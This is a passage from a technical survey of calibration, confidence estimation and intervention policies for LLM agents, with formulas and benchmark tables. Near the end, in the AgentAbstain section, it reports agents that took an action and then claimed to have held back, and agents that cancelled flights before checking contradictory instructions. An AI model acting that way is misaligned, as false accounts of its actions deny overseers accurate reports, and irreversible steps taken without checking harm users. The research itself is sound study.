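| Structure | The number of steps and tokens |

A logistic regression then turns the feature vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability that the run succeeded:

$$c = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + b)$$

This method has the same form as the linear probe for fabricated entities, but its inputs describe a run instead of a single token's activations. One version keeps all 48 features, and a sparse version discards those that contribute little. The researchers chose a simple model because labelled runs are scarce. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, it had a lower average error than neural networks trained on the same data, and its results varied much less.

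The main experiments cover eight benchmarks. A Gemini model graded each answer as right or wrong, and it agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases the experts checked. The table shows ECE, with AUROC in brackets, for short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE).

| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
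| Stated confidence | 0.121 (0.655) | 0.454 (0.593) | 0.656 (0.614) |
| Token probabilities of the last step, temperature-scaled | 0.071 (0.698) | 0.139 (0.610) | 0.436 (0.628) |
| Sparse calibrator | 0.068 (0.752) | 0.102 (0.706) | 0.031 (0.644) |

The calibrator achieved its very low ECE on HLE mostly by learning that the agent usually fails there. Its Brier score of 0.090 suggests that the agent got only about one question in ten right, in which case giving every run a confidence of 0.10 would score about the same. The gain in AUROC on HLE was also small. The improvements on SimpleQA and GPQA are more useful because the calibrator also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

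A developer might hope to train a calibrator on one task and use it on another. Zhang and colleagues compared such transferred calibrators with ones trained on the target task itself. The results for the sparse version are:

| Trained on | Used on | ECE: own training | ECE: transferred | AUROC: own training | AUROC: transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
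| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

The calibrator transferred to HLE had very poor ECE but ranked the runs as well as one trained on HLE, so AUROC was unchanged. Only its overall level of confidence was wrong, probably because agents succeed much more often on MMLU-Pro. A developer could correct that level with a modest number of labelled runs. The transfer from SimpleQA to GPQA is harder to repair because the ranking also got worse.

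The researchers then trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA, which has open-ended tasks that require planning and tools. The general calibrator's ECE of 0.118 was better than the 0.142 from training on GAIA itself, but its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686). Its Brier score of 0.245 is hardly better than the 0.25 from giving every run a confidence of 0.5.

The method adds almost no computation, but it needs token probabilities, which interfaces for many current reasoning models don't provide. It also reflects tool outputs only through their effect on the agent's text, so it may assign high confidence when the agent copies last year's price from a tool with high token probabilities.

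### A network of pipeline stages

*Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (Donaldson, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives each stage of a retrieval pipeline its own uncertainty estimate, because a single score for a run doesn't show where the problem is. The stages are a planner that decides what to look up, an evaluator that judges whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient, and a generator that writes the answer.

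For the planner and evaluator, the software samples ten alternative outputs and measures how much they differ in meaning from the one the agent used. For the generator, it asks the model whether it is sure of its answer and uses the probability of the "yes" token as its estimate. A *Bayesian network*, a graph of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others, combines the three estimates. In principle, it can also show which stage is most likely at fault.

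In this proof of concept, the overall result is OK only if all three stages are OK. If the stages fail independently, the network just multiplies their confidences. The paper gives no probabilities linking one stage's errors to another's, so the network seems to leave out the dependence that would make it better than simple multiplication. Three stages with a confidence of 0.7 each would pass on their own, but together they would give 0.34, below the paper's failure threshold of 0.5.

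Donaldson and colleagues tested two older GPT models on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. AUROC was:

| Benchmark and model | Planner | Evaluator | Generator | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

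On StrategyQA, the planner's and evaluator's signals were worse than chance, and including them made the network worse than the generator alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions require linking several facts, the network beat the generator by 0.017 and 0.010. With 200 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The network's ECE was 0.48 and 0.49 on StrategyQA, but 0.14 and 0.11 on HotpotQA. Donaldson and colleagues take this to mean that the method suits harder tasks. A simpler explanation is that the network gives low confidence estimates on every task, which look well calibrated when the agent is usually wrong. Donaldson and colleagues suggest learning from data how much a failure at each stage matters, so that the network could give less weight to an unreliable planner signal. They compared every estimate with the final answer, so their tests don't show whether the network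 identifies the stage that failed.

### Allowing for recovery

Multiplying stage confidences also ignores agents that repair their mistakes. Tran-Truong and Le, whose 2026 method Lin and colleagues describe, instead model a run as a *Markov chain*, which moves between a few states with fixed probabilities until it reaches success or failure. Let $Q$ contain the probabilities of moving between the unfinished states, and let $\mathbf{b}$ contain the probability of moving from each of them directly to success. The chance of eventual success from each state is then

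$$\mathbf{r} = (I - Q)^{-1}\mathbf{b},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose an agent that is on track finishes successfully with probability 0.3 at each step, gets into trouble with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays on track. An agent in trouble gets back on track with probability 0.4, fails with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays in trouble. The formula gives a 0.9 chance of success for an agent on track and 0.6 for one in trouble. If an agent in trouble could never recover, these chances would be 0.75 and 0.

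Developers can estimate the probabilities from a modest number of past runs, and the calculation takes almost no time. But the result depends on how they define the states. A run in which the agent has just received last year's price would probably count as on track and get the same confidence as every other run in that state.

### Measuring confidence at checkpoints

A confidence estimate meant to guide an agent during a run has to be accurate before the run ends. Lin and colleagues therefore propose the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE). To calculate it, one records the estimated chance that the run will succeed at chosen points in each run, pairs each estimate with the run's final outcome, and computes ECE over all the pairs. This needs no labels for individual steps.

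But pooling checkpoints can hide errors. Suppose 100 runs reach step 1 and 70 of them eventually succeed. The 50 longest runs also reach step 5, and only 20 of those succeed. An agent that always reports 0.6 is 0.10 too low at step 1 and 0.20 too high at step 5. Over all 150 checkpoints, the average outcome is $(70 + 20)/150 = 0.6$, so the pooled error is zero.

Something similar happened in an experiment with Qwen2.5-32B. The agent answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each, and at every step it stated how likely its final answer was to be right. The last column shows its average confidence after *isotonic recalibration*, which fits a new scale to the confidence values without reversing their order.

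| Step | Runs | Success rate | Stated confidence | Recalibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 65.7% | 49.0% | 58.5% |
| 2 | 299 | 65.9% | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| 3 | 256 | 68.0% | 84.2% | 69.4% |
| 4 | 55 | 34.5% | 62.4% | 60.8% |
| 5 | 29 | 27.6% | 55.9% | 59.2% |
| 6 | 15 | 13.3% | 45.3% | 54.7% |

The agent was underconfident at first and overconfident later. Recalibration lowered the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028, but the agent remained overconfident at steps 4 to 6. A developer who saw only the pooled error would overtrust the agent most in long runs, which need the most attention. Lin and colleagues recommend reporting how far confidence is above or below the success rate at each step, along with the number of runs, since few runs reach the late steps.

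The late overconfidence appeared with all four models tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly than Qwen (71.7% against 65.7%), but its pooled error was twice as large, at 0.248. It was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 on average at early checkpoints and 0.608 at late ones, though there were only 13 late checkpoints.

### Comparing confidence with the step number

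The researchers also compared the agents' confidence with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken so far. They fitted the baseline to the outcomes of other runs and tested it on HotpotQA questions and the household simulation ALFWorld. The table gives TC-ECE, with AUROC in brackets.

| Agent and task | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number only |
|---|---|---|---|
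| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 (0.591) | 0.084 (0.630) | 0.046 (0.562) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 (0.533) | 0.193 (0.732) | 0.021 (0.755) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 (0.293) | 0.093 (0.662) | 0.009 (0.768) |

On ALFWorld, the step number predicted success clearly better than the agent's stated chance of success, because successful attempts finish early while failing ones often continue until they run out of steps. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step number but was worse calibrated, and neither difference was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. For Gemini on the same questions, the step number ranked runs no better than chance (AUROC 0.495), and the stated confidence did reliably better.

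Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means its confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed. Its average stated confidence rose from roughly 0.6 in the first ten steps to more than 0.8 in the last ten, when most of the remaining attempts were failing. After recalibration, Llama's pooled error was below 0.001, but only because the new scale gave nearly every checkpoint the same confidence, like the useless constant estimator discussed earlier.

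The product of step confidences ranked runs better than the stated chance of success did in all three cases. Part of its advantage may come from the step number, because a product of numbers below 1 shrinks with every step. On ALFWorld, it did not rank runs better than the step number alone did.

Stated confidence in individual steps and in the whole run could also be wrong in opposite directions. In the last ten steps on ALFWorld, Qwen's confidence in its individual steps was 0.31 too low on average, while its confidence in the whole run was 0.42 too high. Low confidence in a step was still not a reliable sign of an error. Both ALFWorld models stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in the first action that took the agent further from its goal.

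Lin and colleagues also show how easily a test can give a method information it wouldn't have during a run. Telling the HotpotQA baseline how many steps each run would eventually take raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645. The calibrator by Zhang and colleagues uses the number of steps as a feature. This is fair for judging a finished run, but part of the calibrator's advantage may come from run length, and the paper includes no baseline that uses only length.

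In the HotpotQA data, an estimator fitted on 25 labelled runs was better calibrated (lower TC-ECE) than the raw stated confidence in about three quarters of the trials, and one fitted on 200 was better in almost all of them. Adding labelled runs didn't improve AUROC, so better ranking requires a better signal. The experiments didn't include SAUP, UProp, the Bayesian network or the trajectory calibrator, so they can't be used to compare those methods with the step number.

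### A controller that updates by Bayes' rule

In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) propose a controller, outside the models, that keeps a probability for the outcome of the task and updates it after every message from a model or tool. The models and tools can stay as they are. They don't have to report probabilities, because the controller learns from past tasks how much weight to give their messages.

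Let $r_t(y)$ be the controller's probability for outcome $y$ after message $z_t$ from component $i$. The update is

$$r_t(y) \propto r_{t-1}(y)\; p_i(z_t \mid y)^{\alpha_i}.$$

Here $p_i(z_t \mid y)$ is the probability that component $i$ sends message $z_t$ when the outcome is $y$, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight for the component's reliability. When $\alpha_i = 1$, the update is ordinary Bayes' rule, and when $\alpha_i = 0$, the controller ignores the message.

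Suppose the controller estimates a 0.70 probability that a price is right, and a second source confirms it. If that source confirms right prices 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, the probability rises to 0.90 with a weight of 1 and to 0.82 with a weight of 0.5. The lower weight would suit a source that may have copied the first.

The main argument for this design is that a model's token probabilities don't measure the chance that the task succeeds. The drift that Falck and colleagues measured also shows that models don't reliably update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A controller can instead track one quantity that matters for the decision, and developers can check the controller's probabilities against outcomes.

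This design could also catch some tool errors, which most of the methods above largely miss. For example, if recently edited pages usually had the right price in past tasks and old pages often didn't, the controller can lower its confidence when a page is old, even if the agent's text contains no sign of doubt.

The proposal has not been tested in experiments. Papamarkou and colleagues describe their worked examples, such as a team of agents that writes and tests code, as starting points, not complete algorithms. They concede that ordinary prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that it suffers from lacking an explicit probability model. They expect the benefits to appear in longer runs that use more tools and where mistakes have worse consequences.

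The controller also needs past tasks with known outcomes for each component, and what it has learned can become wrong when a tool or the mix of tasks changes. Lin and colleagues note that classical methods for planning under uncertainty usually assume a known model of how the environment behaves. Agents built on language models generally lack such a model, so the methods' guarantees don't automatically apply to them.

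Papamarkou and colleagues suggest making a component's weight proportional to $\exp(-\beta L_i)$, where $L_i$ is its total log loss, a penalty that is larger when the true outcome was given a lower probability. This total grows with every call. A good search tool with an average loss of 0.1 over 100 calls has a total of 10, while a tool no better than a coin toss has a total of about 3.5 after five calls. With $\beta = 1$, the worse tool would get a weight more than 600 times as large. Using the average loss instead of the total would correct this.

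Even with that change, the controller could count the same evidence twice, because a component's own record can't show whether that component copies another. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest lowering the weights when sources may be related, but they list combining evidence from components that share a model or search system as an open research problem.

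## Deciding when to check, ask or stop

A controller might put the probability that a price is right at 0.90, but that number alone doesn't tell the agent whether to report the price. The decision also depends on the cost of a mistake, the cost of a check, and whether anything the agent can still do would help. The main options are:

| Response | When it helps | In the price pipeline |
|---|---|---|
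| Proceed | A mistake is unlikely or cheap | Report the price |
| Repeat the call | The tool fails at random | Retry a search that timed out |
| Consult another source | One source may be wrong | Compare the page with the shop's checkout |
| Ask the user | The request is ambiguous | Ask which size the customer wants |
| Hand over | A person or stronger model would do better | Pass the question to an employee |
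| Stop | Nothing else is likely to help | Say that the price is uncertain |

### The cost threshold

Let $c$ be the confidence that the price is right, $L$ the cost of a mistake and $k$ the cost of a check. Suppose that the check always catches an error and lets the agent correct it. Without the check, the expected loss is $(1-c)L$. With it, the agent only pays $k$. The check is therefore worth making when

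$$(1-c)\,L > k, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad c < 1 - \frac{k}{L}.$$

With a confidence of 0.90 and a check that costs 2, the stakes decide the matter:

| Cost of a mistake | Expected loss without a check | Cost of the check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 | Report the price |
| 50 | 5 | 2 | Check first |

If the penalty for a mistake is 50, the agent should check whenever its confidence is below 0.96. If the penalty is 1, the agent should never check, because the penalty for checking is larger than the penalty for the mistake.

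Lin and colleagues trace this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow, in which a classifier can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The rule needs calibrated confidence. If the agent reports 0.97 confidence in prices that are right 90% of the time, it skips the check even when a mistake costs 50, and loses 3 more per price on average than if it had checked. As with trust levels, it is safer to have program code apply the threshold than to leave it to the model.

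Real checks miss some errors and reject some correct answers. If a check leads to the correction of a wrong price with probability $s$, and makes the agent discard a right one with probability $f$ at a cost of $w$, it is worth making when

$$(1-c)\,s\,L > k + c\,f\,w.$$

In the example with $L = 50$, a check that never rejects a correct price is worth running only if it fixes more than 40% of the errors. If it rejects 5% of correct prices, and each rejection is also a loss of 50, it must fix more than 85%. Repeating a search that keeps returning the same old page fixes no errors ($s = 0$), so it isn't worth doing however high the stakes are.

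The rule for handing a case to an expert is similar, except that the expert can also be wrong. If the expert is right with probability $e$, the agent should hand over when $c < e - k/L$. For example, if an expert is right 95% of the time and costs 2 to consult, the agent should ask when its confidence is below 0.91. If the expert would do no better than the agent on a hard case, the agent should keep the case, even when its confidence is low.

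### Intervention advantage

In a longer run, the benefit of stepping in also depends on what someone can still repair. The *intervention advantage* of an action $i$, given the history $h_t$ of the run so far, is the expected gain from taking that action now over continuing:

$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(i), h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t]$$

$U$ is the net utility of the outcome. Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and stopping 0, and handing over to a stronger model subtracts 0.05. Two runs each have a 0.82 risk of failure, so continuing either one is worth $0.18 - 0.82 = -0.64$. In the first run, the agent is stuck but has done no damage, and the stronger model would succeed 90% of the time. In the second, the agent has probably made an irreversible mistake, and the stronger model would do no better.

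| Run | Advantage of handing over | Advantage of stopping | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck, no damage | 1.39 | 0.64 | Hand over |
| Mistake probably permanent | −0.05 | 0.64 | Stop |

A rule based only on risk must treat the two runs alike. It is enough when the advantage rises steadily with risk, as it does for the perfect price check, where the advantage is $(1-c)L - k$. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. A warning about the email helps most before the agent sends it, so a useful confidence signal must be early as well as accurate.

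Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured the difference in the household simulation ALFWorld. They replayed runs to a chosen point and separately tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting from there. They calculated each controller's *regret*, the utility it lost compared with the best of these options. A controller trained to predict failure had an average regret of 0.513. One trained to predict the utility of handing over, with the same inputs, type of model and decision procedure, had an average regret of 0.094.

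When the predicted risk was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibration can't separate these cases because it doesn't change their order. In the same simulation, it lowered the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. However, the researchers picked new thresholds after recalibrating. A developer who instead derives the threshold from costs still needs calibrated numbers.

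The expert in those tests was an idealised one. The researchers also ran 300 new tasks in which GPT-5.4 took over whenever the controller handed over:

| When the controller hands over | Runs handed over | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| When the predicted risk is high | 48% | 37% |
| When its training on handover outcomes favours it | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The better controller needed fewer handovers and succeeded more often. But its average utility was only 0.030 higher than that of giving up at the first decision in every task, because more than half of the runs didn't succeed and each failure cancels out a success. The risk-based controller scored 0.136 lower than giving up.

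The benefit also depends on having a useful intervention. On two sets of reasoning questions, the only intervention was to have the same model verify its answer and try again. Regret fell by just 0.029 and 0.019, and the smaller reduction could be due to chance.

### Interventions that break working runs

Stepping in can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, had a small critic model watch agents and predict failure. When it predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to its context. Let $p$ be the failure rate without interventions, $r$ the share of failing runs that interventions rescue, and $d$ the share of successful runs that they ruin. The success rate then changes by

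$$pr - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$.

The critic predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. Yet even the least harmful version of the intervention cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotpotQA from 64.0% to 38.5%. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3% with the version that worked best for it. On ALFWorld, where Qwen-3-8B almost always failed without intervention, intervening raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The researchers estimate that even perfect failure prediction would add only 4 to 8 percentage points.

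They recommend a pilot with 50 tasks before deployment. For Qwen on ALFWorld, the pilot gave $r = 12\%$ and $d = 56\%$, so interventions should help if more than 82% of runs fail. About 89% failed, and the full test confirmed the improvement. But at a success rate of 11%, 50 tasks produce only five or six successes, so a pilot like this gives a very rough estimate of $d$, which measures the harm.

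### Filtering uncertain function calls

Another option is to block a doubtful call before the tool runs. Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, do this in three steps:

1. The model writes the call two to five times for the same request.
2. Software measures how much the versions differ, using their text and, if available, the token probabilities and the model's activations.
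3. A small trained classifier estimates how unreliable the call is. Above a threshold, the agent answers "I don't know" instead of making the call.

To get training data cheaply, the researchers started from calls they knew to be right and had GPT-4.1-mini write new user questions for them.

Their metric, the *IDK Score*, penalises wrong calls. With $C$ right calls and $I$ wrong ones among $N$ cases,

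$$\mathrm{IDKS} = \frac{C - I}{N},$$

and an "I don't know" counts as zero. An agent with 70 right and 30 wrong calls scores 0.40. If a filter removes 20 of the wrong calls and 5 of the right ones, the score rises to 0.55, although the share of requests with a right call falls from 70% to 65%.

Under this metric, a call that is right with probability $c$ adds $c - (1-c)$ on average, so it is worth making whenever $c$ is above 0.5. That threshold is far too lenient for payments. If a wrong payment does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be about 0.98. Broecker and colleagues note that developers can adjust the penalty.

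The table shows IDK Scores for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Test | No filter | Filter using text only | Filter using all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen (mixed synthetic calls) | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.541 |
| No suitable function available | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.229 |
| Simple Python calls | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| Simple Java calls | −0.100 | 0.050 | −0.010 |

Always answering "I don't know" would score 0, so the full filter did slightly worse on Java than never making a call. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because a group of calls counted as right only if every version was right. This lowers the unfiltered score below that of an ordinary agent that writes each call once.

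The filter misses errors that the model makes consistently. In one case, the model passed a list of whole numbers instead of decimals in all five versions. The filter can also block harmless variation, such as between `3x^2` and `3*x^2`. Because it checks the call before the tool runs, it can't detect when a correct search returns last year's price.

### When to ask the user

A single low confidence score doesn't show whether the task is hard or the request is unclear. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore had agents report two numbers at every step. *Action confidence* is the agent's confidence that its next action will help. *Request uncertainty* is 0 if the request is complete, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. When request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the agent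 has to ask for clarification.

Matsnev tested this with five models on ALFWorld and a simulated online shop, after removing details from half of the tasks. A shopping request might lose the product's colour, for example. An agent that asked about an incomplete request received the original version. F1 combines the share of questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. The table gives averages over the models. Its last row follows from half of the requests being incomplete and isn't from the paper.

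| Method | ALFWorld: F1 | Right decisions | Shop: F1 | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence value | 0.39 | 58% | 0.18 | 32% |
| One value, kept in the agent's context | 0.50 | 63% | 0.21 | 29% |
| Two separate values | 0.68 | 68% | 0.46 | 49% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty worked clearly better than using one confidence value. In the shop, though, agents that separated them still decided no better than chance. The agents with one value did even worse because they asked about complete requests more often than incomplete ones. Perhaps a detailed request is harder to match to a product, and the agents mistook that difficulty for a problem with the request.

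Reporting a second confidence value may also make agents worse at the task. Across all models and benchmarks, the average success rate was 28.6% with one value and 27.0% with two, a difference small enough to be chance. But GPT-5.1's success rate on simulated websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do.

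The value of a question also depends on whether the answer would change the agent's response. Suppose a customer asks the price of a product that comes in two equally likely sizes. Asking which size they want would resolve one bit of uncertainty, but if both sizes cost the same, the agent should report the price without asking.

### Knowing when not to act

*AgentAbstain* tests agents for both too much and too little caution, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in only one detail, and the agent should complete one and decline or ask for clarification on the other. In one pair, the agent has to save the boarding pass for a particular booking, but one version of the instruction leaves out the booking number. An agent that always acts or always declines gets no pair right, and one that decides at random whether to act gets at most 25% right.

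The best of 17 models got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. Models with almost the same score can have opposite weaknesses:

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should not | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |

These models now have successors, but greater ability may not solve the problem. Models that completed one task in a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to handle the other correctly.

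Agents had the most trouble recognising contradictory evidence as a reason to stop. They got only 28% of those pairs right, compared with 67% when they lacked a necessary tool. When the reason to stop emerged during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned that information. The agent that took a tool's verdict as proof of something the tool doesn't check made a related mistake. Such a check has $s = 0$ for that error in the cost formula, so a favourable verdict should not have reassured the agent.

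The agents were also barely more cautious when the stakes were higher. Among tasks they should not have carried out, they declined 63.0% of those that would change something, such as sending an email, and 62.0% of those that only asked for information. Under the cost threshold, they should be more cautious when an action is hard to undo.

In 2.6% of these runs, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. They could have avoided this by checking the new booking first and cancelling last.

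### What caution costs

A check can be worthwhile even if it finds no error. At a calibrated confidence of 0.90, nine out of ten checks find no error on average. Suppose each check adds a loss of 2 and each mistake adds a loss of 50. Ten checks then add 20 but prevent one mistake on average, which avoids a loss of 50. If a mistake adds a loss of only 1, the same ten checks add 20 to avoid 1. We therefore can't judge whether an agent is too cautious from the number of checks that find nothing unless we also know the losses from checks and mistakes.

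The studies account for excessive caution in different ways:

| Study | What counts against caution | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.05 per handover, 0.01 per step, and no reward for quitting | Differences in stakes between tasks |
| Vasudev and colleagues | Successful runs that an intervention ruins | Delay and the cost of running the critic |
| Broecker and colleagues | Right calls that the filter blocks | The extra versions of each call |
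| Matsnev | Questions about complete requests, and lower task success | The user's time |
| *AgentAbstain* | Failure on tasks the agent should complete | Whether the agent was too cautious or just unable to do the task |

Only Zhang and colleagues penalize delay. In the other tests, an agent could repeat every call or ask more questions than a customer would tolerate, and the extra waiting time would not lower its score.
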